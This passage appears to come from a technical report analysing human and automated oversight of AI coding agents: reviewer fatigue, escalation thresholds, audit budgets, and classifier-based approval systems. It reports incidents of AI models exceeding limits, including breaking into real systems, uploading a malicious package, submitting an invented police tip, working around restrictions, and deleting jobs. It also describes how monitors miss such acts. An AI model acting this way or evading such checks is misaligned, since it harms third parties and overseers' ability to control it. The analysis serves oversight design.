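A reviewer who saw a random 40 of the 200 actions would catch 1.9 dangerous ones, half as many as under full review. To match full review, a monitor that selects 40 actions has to be about twice as good as chance, which isn't a demanding standard. Reducing the number of prompts therefore helps only if most of the dropped requests are harmless. A developer who exempts all Python commands because they appear often is selecting by frequency, which may have little to do with danger.

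In Turan's model, an extra review does harm only if it comes before the review of a dangerous action. If the reviewer answered the 40 selected requests first and then the other 160, they would catch about 8.0 dangerous actions, more than with the 40 alone. An agent needs an answer to each permission prompt before it goes on to the next, so its reviewer can't reorder them, but people who audit finished work can start with the most suspicious cases. Adding reviewers would also help, since four people who each answered 50 of the 200 requests would together catch about 8.7 dangerous actions.

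### The best escalation rate

Turan used the formula to find the best rate of escalation, which means passing an action to a human instead of deciding it automatically. The test set had 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan deliberately included many hard cases, such as installing a package, deploying to a test server, or deleting a folder that looks important but isn't. Turan judged that 42 of the actions were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should be blocked.

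A monitor gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Fixed rules scored the clear cases, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku model scored the others. Actions at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer, and the rest ran automatically. Turan varied the threshold and counted how many actions in the "approval" and "blocked" groups got through, either because the monitor allowed them or because the tired reviewer approved them.

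| Reviewer's capacity C | Best escalation rate | Danger let through at the best rate | Danger let through at full escalation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At every capacity, escalating all actions was less safe than escalating about two-thirds of them. Safety rises and then falls as the escalation rate increases, because the monitor allows dangerous actions when it escalates too few, and the reviewer starts allowing them when too many are escalated.

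Turan says that this shape follows from the assumed fatigue curve and is not a finding about people. The simulation does show how much the result depends on that assumption. In a separate calculation with a reviewer who never makes a mistake, Turan counted a missed "blocked" action as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and a missed "approval" action as 5 times as bad. The policy with the lowest total penalty was then to escalate almost everything, partly because the weak monitor could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all of the safe ones.

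An escalation rate of 64 percent is a poor target because it comes from Turan's set, in which 83 of the 125 actions, about 66 percent, counted as dangerous. Even a perfect monitor would have had to escalate 83 actions for the reviewer to see every dangerous one. If only 1 percent of an agent's actions are dangerous, a decent monitor can escalate a far smaller share. The number of requests also matters more in this model than the percentage. Escalating 64 percent means 80 reviews for 125 actions but 1,280 for 2,000. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about escalation in general, that a percentage isn't a policy without the expected number of cases for human review.

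The gap between the last two columns may also be larger than usual. If the dangerous actions had been spread evenly through the list, about 52 percent of them would get through under the formula at full escalation with C = 25, rather than 57 percent. The dangerous actions presumably came later than average, after harmless ones had already tired the reviewer. Turan's count also treats all dangerous actions alike, so a policy that lets fewer through could still be worse if those include the most destructive ones.

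### Disagreement over what counts as risky

Since the labels are one person's judgment, Turan checked how much they might differ from someone else's. An AI model labeled the 125 actions three times, in the role of a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and one who follows compliance rules strictly. Turan measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, written κ, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

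A κ of 0 means reviewers agree only as often as chance would predict, and 1 means they always agree. The three simulated reviewers reached 0.52, about halfway between. The cautious and strict reviewers mostly agreed (0.71 on a pairwise version of κ), while the pragmatic one agreed much less with either (0.42 and 0.47). The majority verdict matched Turan's label for 74 percent of the actions.

These figures measure disagreement among characters played by the model, not among people. Turan's instructions gave the characters different attitudes to risk, which made some disagreement almost certain. Real developers might agree more, or disagree about other things.

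In the approval game, 46 percent of human players approved `cat ~/.zshrc`, which displays the settings file for a developer's command line. Many developers keep secret access keys in that file and many others don't, so the right answer depends on whose computer it is (scalex.dev). In 59 percent of cases, players also blocked a command that pointed a package installer to an internal company server, although the game's developer had intended the command to be harmless.

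More context could settle cases like these, because a developer can find out what is in their own settings file. It wouldn't settle whether an agent should ask before a moderately risky step, such as deploying to a test server, because that depends on how much risk a person is willing to accept. Turan's simulated reviewers disagreed mostly about steps like this.

Differences in risk tolerance also affect the reviewer's workload. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of the 125 actions safe and the pragmatic one 87, so the base rate of unsafe actions was 64 percent by the first reviewer's judgment and 30 percent by the second's. A monitor that followed the cautious reviewer's judgment would send a pragmatic developer more than twice as many requests as that developer thought necessary. If the model of fatigue is correct, the developer would then be less likely to catch the actions that everyone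 considers dangerous.

### Learning to defer

Turan doesn't claim the idea of a tiring reviewer as new, but takes it from research on learning to defer. In this field, a program learns both to answer a question and to recognize when it should leave the answer to a human expert. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, trace its origins to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on programs that can decline to answer. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues showed that such a program does better if it considers the particular expert's strengths and biases. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag developed a sound method for training the two parts together in 2020. The best policy is to pass a case x to the expert when

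P(expert is right | x) ≥ P(program is right | x).

In most of this work, the expert's chance of being right depends on the case but not on how many cases came before it. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024) added limits on how many cases each expert can handle in a given period, such as a working day. The length of the period matters because someone who can review 1,000 cases in a month can't review them all in one day. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) lets experts become congested, so the penalty for asking depends on the state of the queue.

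*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) makes the expert's accuracy depend on workload, which is the idea Turan borrows. The simulated expert's accuracy rises during a short warm-up, then falls along an S-shaped curve toward a minimum. Only the cases that the program passes on add to the expert's workload, so the program has to account for how each one will affect the expert's later answers. It might pass a hard image to a fresh expert in the morning and classify a similar one itself in the afternoon.

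Zhang and colleagues tested the method on image classification with simulated experts, averaging accuracy over different divisions of work between the program and the expert. Their method beat the best competing one by 0.8 percentage points when the expert hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue, and 5.0 points with rapid fatigue.

Mou and colleagues' program uses the expert's recent record of right and wrong answers and a pattern over time that it learned in training, rather than a prescribed curve. Tested on the recorded answers of three people who had labeled images, it was 0.8 to 3.8 points more accurate than a program that ignored time, though the smallest gain was within the margin of error. In simulations based on the same people, the time pattern accounted for most of the gain. Withholding all feedback about the expert's answers lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points.

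These methods are difficult to apply to permission prompts because they require known right answers. Someone can later check whether an image shows a cat, but often nobody finds out whether a refused command would have done harm. Mou and colleagues also point out that a program learns about the expert only from the cases it passes on, so a program that passes on few cases can't detect when the expert has recovered.

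The two settings also differ in what happens when nobody asks the human. In learning to defer, the program gives its own answer, which is often right. In Turan's simulation, an action that the monitor doesn't escalate runs. A monitor that sends a tired reviewer fewer requests would then let more actions run without review just when the reviewer is busiest. If the monitor's judgment is poor, blocking or postponing some of those actions would be safer, but it would slow the agent down.

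### The assumed curve and measured decline

Turan's reviewer starts out perfect and never falls below 20 percent. The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, so even their early rate was below the minimum for Turan's reviewer. Radiologists' performance declined far less in a 1997 study that Zhang and colleagues cite. Their rate of correctly calling patients back for further tests fell from 78 to 66 percent over 100 consecutive readings.

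The next table applies each curve to the earlier example of 200 actions, 10 of them dangerous. It assumes that the testers' catch rate stays at 17 percent for the first 50 prompts and then drops to 5 percent, and that the radiologists' rate falls steadily to 66 percent over the first 100 cases and stays there.

| Curve | Caught if the reviewer sees all 200 | Caught if the reviewer sees 40, including 8 dangerous ones |
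|---|---|---|
| Turan's assumption, C = 25 | 3.8 | 7.5 |
| Anthropic's testers | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Radiologists | 6.9 | 6.1 |

With the radiologists' curve, the result reverses, and asking about everything is better. A set of 40 actions would do better only if it contained all ten dangerous ones, since nine would lead to only 6.8 catches. Fewer approvals are therefore safer only if fatigue reduces detection steeply enough to outweigh the dangerous actions that the monitor leaves out.

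The testers' catch rate fell steeply enough to make the smaller set safer, but the benefit was small because they caught so little to begin with. About 8.6 of the 10 dangerous actions would get through with the smaller set, compared with 9.2 under full review. Multiplying a whole curve by a constant changes how much safer one set is than the other, but not which one is safer. A company whose reviewers resemble these testers would gain more by raising their initial catch rate than by finding the ideal number of prompts.

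Neither group is a good model for developers. Radiologists have years of training and expect to find disease, whereas the testers had little reason to be careful.

Performance can also change in ways the formula leaves out. Mou and colleagues cite a workshop where 197 radiologists read mammograms. The radiologists wrongly flagged about 17 percent of healthy cases in the early morning and 28 percent in the late morning. A reviewer who changed in this way would refuse more harmless actions, which is the opposite of rubber-stamping. Mou and colleagues also use a study which found that trainee radiologists got worse over the working day but partly recovered after midday breaks. Turan's formula does not include recovery. If a break returned ℓ to zero, a reviewer with C = 25 who answered the 200 requests in eight batches of 25, with a break between batches, would catch all ten dangerous actions.

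Turan says the obvious next step is a study that fits r(ℓ) to real reviewers. Such a study could plant dangerous requests at random points in people's sessions, but it would need a lot of data. If the true catch rate fell from 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent late, researchers would need about 100 planted requests at each stage for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. They would need several times as many to trace the shape of the curve between those stages.

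## Human audits of what automated monitors flag

Staff who audit an agent's past actions usually look only at those a monitor has flagged, and they can review only as many as the audit budget allows. The audit budget is the number of cases human reviewers can examine, or the hours they can work, in a given period. Many control schemes that researchers have proposed for untrusted AI systems also assume that trusted human review is scarce.

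### From action to response

The agents' software records their actions. A monitor, often another AI model, scores the records and flags those that score above a threshold. Staff examine as many flags as they have time for and decide whether each one shows a real problem. If it does, someone responds, for instance by revoking the agent's access, repairing the damage or warning the people affected.

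If staff choose flags at random, the share of all dangerous actions that they find is

monitor catch rate × share of flags audited × auditor catch rate.

The auditors' daily experience depends on another figure, the share of flagged actions that are dangerous.

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, 10 of them dangerous. The monitor misses 17 percent of the dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. Staff can audit 100 flags a day.

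On an average day the monitor flags 8.3 of the 10 dangerous actions and about 400 harmless ones. Only 2 percent of its flags are correct, even though it wrongly flags just one harmless action in 250. Staff audit roughly a quarter of the flags, which include about two dangerous actions. An auditor who recognizes 90 percent of the dangerous actions they review finds about 1.8 of the day's 10, and one who recognizes 50 percent finds about 1.

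Most dangerous actions go uncaught because the audit budget covers only 100 of the 408 daily flags. With the better auditor, 1.7 dangerous actions a day escape the monitor, 6.3 are flagged but never audited, and 0.2 are audited but overlooked. Halving the monitor's miss rate would raise the number caught each day only from 1.8 to 2.0. Halving its false-alarm rate would raise it to 3.6, because harmless flags would take up fewer of the 100 audits. Reading all 408 flags at ten minutes each would take 68 hours a day, a full day's work for eight or nine people.

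The monitor still helps a great deal. Without it, staff who audited 100 random actions a day would come across a dangerous one about once in 100 days.

The example's base rate of 0.01 percent is plausible. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the company's monitoring found a model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01 percent of its responses. The true rate may be higher because this count excludes anything the monitor missed.

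### Reading the riskiest flags first

Staff can do much better than reading flags at random if the monitor gives each flag a risk score. They then read the 100 flags with the highest scores. The relevant quantity is the share of all true flags that are among those 100. The table keeps the other numbers from the example.

| Which 100 flags staff read | Dangerous actions among them | Found by a 90% auditor | Found by a 50% auditor |
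|---|---|---|---|
| A random 100 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Top 100, with three-quarters of the true flags | 6.2 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Top 100, with all of the true flags | 8.3 | 7.5 | 4.2 |

With the ranking in the second row, an auditor who overlooks half of the dangerous actions still finds more than the better auditor finds in a random set. Ranking may also make auditors more alert, because it raises the share of true flags among those they read from 2 to 6 percent. The hypothetical reviewer with a d′ of 3 would catch 58 percent of dangerous actions when 2 percent of flags are true and 72 percent when 6 percent are.

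A good score combines the probability that something is wrong with the harm it would do. An auditor should review a 5 percent chance that an agent deleted a customer database before a 50 percent chance that it wasted an afternoon of someone's work.

With ranking, staff who never read past the hundredth flag won't learn if some kind of dangerous action always scores low. A company could audit the top 80 flags each day and a random 20 of the others. In the second row of the table, about two dangerous actions a day fall below the top 100, so the random audits would include one of them about once a week.

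Staff learn much less from randomly auditing actions that the monitor did not flag. About one in 59,000 of these is dangerous, so at 20 audits a day staff would come across one about every eight years. To measure how much the monitor misses, a company would do better to plant dangerous actions and count how many the monitor flags.

### What a clean audit proves

Suppose auditors read 3,000 random actions and find nothing wrong. If a share p of all actions is dangerous, the probability that a random sample of n actions contains none is

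(1 − p)ⁿ.

With n = 3,000 and p = 0.1 percent, the chance of a clean sample is 5 percent. At any higher rate of dangerous actions, a clean sample would be even less likely. The company can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is at most about 0.1 percent. For other sample sizes, the bound is roughly 3/n.

This holds only if the auditors never miss anything. Auditors with a catch rate of c find dangerous actions at a rate of c × p, so the bound rises to

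3 / (c × n).

If the auditors catch half, the same clean audit shows only that the rate is at most 0.2 percent. If they caught only about 14 percent, as Anthropic's testers did at their permission prompts, the bound would be 0.7 percent.

For the company in the example, even the bound of 0.1 percent is too loose to be much use, because it allows 100 dangerous actions a day, ten times the real number. At the real rate, a sample of 3,000 would contain no dangerous action 74 percent of the time, so the audit would usually find none even though ten happened every day. To lower the bound to 0.01 percent, flawless auditors would have to review 30,000 cases without finding a dangerous action, which would take all their reviewing capacity for 300 days.

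A clean audit also covers only the cases the auditors sampled from. In July 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were supposed to work in a sealed environment, but a setup mistake had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic had scanned about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed a model could have got online, but an AI agent helping with the search missed a set that should have been included. In August, staff found that set while gathering material for the outside evaluator METR, and it contained a fourth incident, from January.

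Anthropic then widened the search to 481 million transcripts. A first automated pass looked for signs of internet access and picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. One person reading those 9.2 million at five minutes each would have needed almost 400 years of full-time work. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four known incidents is limited evidence that the search is thorough, because a method that catches only half of all incidents would find all four 6 percent of the time. The four may also have been easier to find than most, since people already knew about them. The result makes many further incidents of this kind unlikely, but it can't rule out a few.

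### How much developers monitor and read

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the security blog ai.rud.is, summarizes Anthropic's 186-page account of its risks and safeguards from February to July. Two monitors check the company's internal use of its models after the fact. One reads only the model's output, and the other also reads the prompt.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share monitored |
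|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent software | Output | All |
| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Tool calls with significant effects from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

According to ai.rud.is, the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its rating of misalignment risk all occurred in the traffic with 0.2 percent coverage. How serious this gap is depends on whether the monitor samples whole runs or single responses. If it samples whole runs, it examines one in 500. If it samples single responses, it has a 63 percent chance of examining at least one from a run of 500 responses, though a single response might look harmless out of context.

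People review far less than the monitors process. A second automated stage removes false alarms, leaving researchers about 50 trajectories (records of individual agent runs) to examine each week. The worked example assumed a much higher rate of 100 audits a day.

OpenAI has reported wider coverage, with its most powerful models monitoring 99.9 percent of its internal coding traffic and the more serious cases going to human reviewers within 30 minutes. Over five months and tens of millions of trajectories, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and none triggered the highest level, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. Many of the 1,000 came from OpenAI's deliberate tests. The total is about 46 a week, close to Anthropic's 50, although the companies don't count quite the same thing.

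So few cases can be enough if the automated stages choose them well. Suppose a second stage in the worked example discarded 95 percent of the false flags and 20 percent of the true ones. About 27 flags a day would remain, a quarter of them true. Staff could read every one, and an auditor who catches 90 percent would find about 6 of the 10 dangerous actions, compared with 1.8 from a random 100 flags. However, people would never see 1.7 dangerous actions a day that the first monitor had caught. If the filter instead discarded 80 percent of the true flags, the auditor would find only 1.5 dangerous actions a day, and the shorter list would not show that the others were missing.

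OpenAI also found that its monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported on their own initiative. This is encouraging, but employees report only what they notice, and the monitor matters most for actions that nobody notices. The monitor raised no alerts at the highest level, which would be strong evidence that such behavior is very rare if the monitor reliably recognized it. With no real cases available, OpenAI has to test this on artificial ones.

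Anthropic ran new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning, on the transcripts of its cybersecurity incidents. It found that the monitors would have missed the worst incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, and the monitors took this to mean that nobody was at risk. A human auditor who relied on the same reasoning might make the same mistake.

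### Breaks in the chain

The formula leaves out activity that no monitor covers. In one case described by ai.rud.is, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The company wasn't logging that employee's AI use. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started more agents with permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. People found out because the jobs were missing. Anthropic thinks the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Since nothing was flagged, an auditor reviewing flags could not have caught the deletion, even with unlimited time.

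Flags may also never reach human reviewers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and involved people chatting with Claude to provide training feedback, rather than agents. A setting meant only for internal use turned off the filters that block dangerous biological requests and stopped suspicious activity from being recorded, so nothing went to reviewers. Anthropic later ran a classifier over the transcripts it still had. Apart from deliberate tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no concerning misuse in them (as ai.rud.is recounts). That result is reassuring only to the extent that the classifier works and the missing transcripts resemble the others.

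Automated monitors sometimes flag more than people can review. Anthropic trains its models on tasks called environments, some of which reward a model for cheating. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing environments faster than it could vet them. A person had to rule on every flagged environment, and problems accumulated faster than staff could filter or fix them. In April the company stopped changing its environments for about a month, rebuilt the review process, and flagged more than 10 percent of the environments in use.

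Some reviewers had also dismissed correct flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The low-prevalence effect may have contributed, if most of the flags were false. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag, which should reduce such mistakes. But if each dismissal takes longer to justify, reviewers will get through fewer flags.

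### Delay and the October 2026 incidents

Finding a dangerous action late is less useful than finding it early. On October 9, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described cases in which Claude had acted in ways it should not have on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data behind an access restriction, and got around limits on its own web tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal. Most of the cases involved what it calls persistence, where the model "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026)).

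The case with the clearest timeline involved the Philadelphia police. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had been assigned to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages, one of which belonged to a police site about unsolved murders. On the night of July 18, the model filled in the site's tip form and claimed to recall "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on September 28, and told the police nine days after that, on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable.

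The tip did little harm because it was marked as spam and never reached homicide investigators, and Anthropic's oversight had no part in that. If a detective had received the tip in July, the police could have learned from a September audit that the lead was worthless, but they could not have recovered the time spent on it.

An auditor might also have easily approved the tip. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms. An auditor who checked the tip against that list could have found no violation, though the problem would have been obvious to one who asked whether anybody would want an AI model to send invented evidence to the police.

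Anthropic's review practices at the time made slow discovery likely. It monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it acknowledged in August that it generally ran automated reviews afterward, on only a sample of transcripts. A single form in an apparently harmless task could easily fall outside that sample. The January break-in went undiscovered for even longer, about seven months.

Delay matters most when the same fault can recur. If an agent submits one false form a day, a team that finds the fault after 72 days has 72 forms to retract, rather than the one it would have if it found the fault the next day. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations and said it was changing the model's training. Both measures may prevent similar incidents, and would have prevented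 more if Anthropic had taken them in July.

A long queue delays human review even when the monitor flags problems immediately. In the worked example, 408 flags arrive each day and staff read 100. If they read them in order of arrival, the backlog grows by 308 a day, and after a month a new flag waits about three months for a reader. Adding a few auditors would slow the growth without stopping it. The company would do better to read the most serious new flags first and accept that it will never read many of the others.

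Published response times can make oversight look faster than it is, because they are often measured from when the company learns of a problem. In April 2026, contractors used a flaw in a data-collection platform to obtain a key to Anthropic's models. ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it, but one unreleased model had been reachable for roughly two weeks. OpenAI's 30-minute figure covers getting a case to a human reviewer, but not the time the reviewer needs to understand the case and act on it. For someone harmed by an agent, the relevant time runs from the agent's action until somebody stops or repairs the damage.

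Even a 30-minute delay is too long for an action that takes a second and can't be undone. After the July disclosures, Anthropic deployed a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. That person can investigate what the agent was trying to do, but only after the classifier has stopped it.

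## Replacing the human approver with an AI classifier

A classifier can decide on ordinary actions as well as escape attempts. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier answers most permission prompts the user would otherwise see. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature on March 24 as a preview for customers on the Team plan. Anthropic opened it to all users in July and began making it the default in August.

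### One request, three checks

Anthropic keeps a log of cases in which its own staff's agents went too far. In one, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are separate lines of work on a shared project). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, selected those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic says such a command would go through three checks in auto mode.

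Claude Code first compares the action with a fixed list of tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files. Tools on the list run immediately, and so do actions the user has exempted with a narrow rule, such as one allowing a code formatter. Auto mode suspends rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, like the broad Python rules many users have written, because otherwise the most dangerous commands would never reach the classifier. The deletion command is not on the list, so it goes to the next check.

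The next check allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review and undo them with version control. Deleting branches on a server is not an edit of this kind, so this check does not allow it.

All remaining actions go to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder. In March the classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and worked in two stages. In the first, fast stage, the model answers only yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Most actions pass this stage and run. If the fast stage flags an action, the model receives the same material and reasons step by step. It looks for a rule that forbids the action, then for an exception, and then for evidence that the user asked for the action. Here it would block the deletion, because the command destroys shared work that may be impossible to recover and the user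 may have meant only the branches on their own computer.

The agent receives the refusal with a reason and an instruction to find a safer path rather than try to get around the block. It might delete only the local branches or ask the user which ones to remove. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. If a script started the agent and nobody is there to ask, the process ends.

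Isolated mistakes by the classifier would rarely trigger these limits. At the 0.4 percent false-alarm rate Anthropic reported in March, an agent would take about 5,000 harmless actions to collect 20 blocks. A session that reaches a limit more likely involves an agent that keeps trying something forbidden, or a task the rules don't fit.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, which contain the actual commands. The software removes the agent's explanations, because the agent could argue persuasively but falsely, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It also removes the results of tool calls, since these include text from files and websites where an outsider may have planted instructions.

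Anthropic tested other combinations of inputs. When the classifier also received the agent's messages and the tool results, it became worse at catching overreach. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The classifier doesn't receive tool results, which limits what it can check. If an agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that job, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the ID or invented it. It can evaluate a script the agent wrote during the session, because the contents appear in a tool call. If the script was already in the project, the classifier receives only the command that runs it, much like a developer who sees only `npm test`. By August, Anthropic had given the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether an upload would go to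 a public or private destination.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, measured how much harm gets past approvers that judge an action from text. They built 102 tasks in which the user asks an agent to run a tool that secretly deletes or overwrites a file. Harm occurred in 63 percent of these tasks with auto mode and 72 percent with no approval. On 682 more varied tasks, the figures were 14.8 and 19.7 percent. These results are only a rough guide to the design and don't measure how auto mode performs with Claude, because the agent and the classifier both ran on models from companies other than Anthropic, and the runs without approval used different agent software.

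Wu and colleagues built Caper, a system that runs each command in a sandbox, then shows an AI reviewer what changed. If the reviewer objects, Caper restores the earlier state. Harm fell to 8 percent on the tasks with hidden deletions, and Caper blocked only 1 percent of harmless tasks that used the same commands. Without this evidence, the same reviewer blocked 62 percent of those harmless tasks. Better information therefore helped more than a stricter classifier would have. Caper can't undo effects that leave the sandbox, so Wu and colleagues switched off network access, which many real tasks need.

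### The March 2026 error rates

Anthropic tested auto mode on three sets of actions before the launch.

| Test | Actions | Error | Fast stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | 10,000 | False alarm | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real cases of overreach | 52 | Miss | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Miss | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage reduced false alarms from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 actions, but the classifier then missed more than twice as much overreach. If the first two rows describe the same classifier, its d′ rose from about 2.9 to 3.6, which means it became better at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones as well as less cautious. The human reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment had a d′ of 1.3 to 1.8, although on different and probably harder cases.

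The 17 percent miss rate comes from about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. The test therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a classifier to detect.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts published by Anthropic, reports that about 10 percent of session transcripts at Gusto, a software company that uses auto mode, contained a block. Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but false alarms alone could produce the same figure. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, about 10 percent of sessions with 26 harmless actions would contain at least one block. To tell whether the classifier is useful, Gusto would have to check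 how many of the blocked actions were unwanted.

### Consent to something else

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. For example, a user might write "Clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent then force-pushes, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The request is related to the action but doesn't mention overwriting anything. The classifier also sometimes took the approval of one action as permission for a similar one later. Anthropic tried to correct this with different instructions, but none helped more than it hurt.

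When a main agent delegates a task to a subagent, it becomes harder to tell what the user consented to, because from inside the subagent the task looks like a request from the user. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the main agent hands it over, when the classifier can still compare it with what the user wrote.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode for this weakness in April, using 128 requests to administer software systems. Each made the user's goal clear but left open which items the agent should change, how far the effects might spread or how risky the action was. The agents took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81 percent of those that went beyond what the user had authorized.

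Part of the problem was that the classifier never reviews edits inside the project, which made up 37 percent of the actions. In clean-up tasks, agents without the usual command-line tool often achieved the same effect by editing the files that record the system's state. The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it reviewed. It blocked about 30 percent of the unauthorized actions and 32 percent of the authorized ones, so it was no better than chance at telling them apart.

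Ji and colleagues chose deliberately ambiguous requests and say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17 percent, which comes from a different kind of work. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since April. But ambiguous requests are common in ordinary work, and users have an advantage over any outside reviewer in judging them, because the person who wrote "clean up old branches" usually knows which branches they meant.

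### The comparison of flagged sessions

In August, Anthropic published a comparison of manual approval and auto mode in real use, alongside its experiment with 1,053 testers. The comparison covered sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant damage comparable to deleting rows from a live company database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Anthropic says manual approval did worse at every severity level it tested.

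These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and the announcement doesn't include the number of sessions flagged in each mode. The shares could therefore differ even if the modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 63 of which contained serious unrequested harm. If the system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares would be 6.3 and 2.4 percent. This could happen if auto mode's longer sessions set off more false flags. But if a flag usually means that the agent attempted something dangerous, the percentages show how often such attempts succeeded, which is a fairer comparison.

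The people and tasks also differed. In May and June, users had to opt in to auto mode, and Anthropic had warned them not to replace careful review of high-stakes infrastructure with it. Those who followed this advice kept manual approval for work in which an agent could damage a live database, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. But auto mode sessions probably contained more actions, and so more opportunities for harm, which would make auto mode look worse.

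Having a model grade the sessions may also have favored auto mode. If the grader makes the same mistake about consent as the classifier, it will count a force-push after "Clean up the PR" as something the user requested, and the comparison will leave out that harm. Such cases can occur in manual sessions too, but they probably make up a larger share of the harm in auto mode, because the classifier stops more of the obvious cases. People could grade a sample blind, using transcripts with all signs of the mode removed.

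Anthropic also had a commercial reason to want this result. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default, which makes the product more useful for long tasks. That doesn't make the comparison wrong, and the company published its unflattering 17 percent figure. But the difference between 6.3 and 2.4 percent is weak evidence of auto mode's effect, because users chose their own mode. Anthropic could have learned much more by switching the default for a random half of accounts and measuring serious harm per 10,000 sessions in both halves.

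### OpenAI's Auto-review

Codex works inside a sandbox and needs approval mainly to act outside it. Since April 2026, a separate Codex agent can answer those requests instead of the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewing agent approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

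The user therefore faced three questions instead of 720. The sandbox had already settled more than 90 percent of the actions using fixed limits rather than an AI model's judgment.

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review |
|---|---|---|
| Actions reviewed | Everything except safe tools, narrow exemptions and edits inside the project | Requests that would otherwise need the user's approval, mostly to leave the sandbox |
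| Agent's messages | Hidden | Visible, apart from private reasoning |
| Tool results | Hidden, apart from selected facts | Visible in a shortened transcript |
| When the agent must stop | 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session | 3 refusals in a row or 10 in the last 50 reviews, within one turn |
| Overreach missed | 17% of 52 real cases | 9.7% of synthetic cases |

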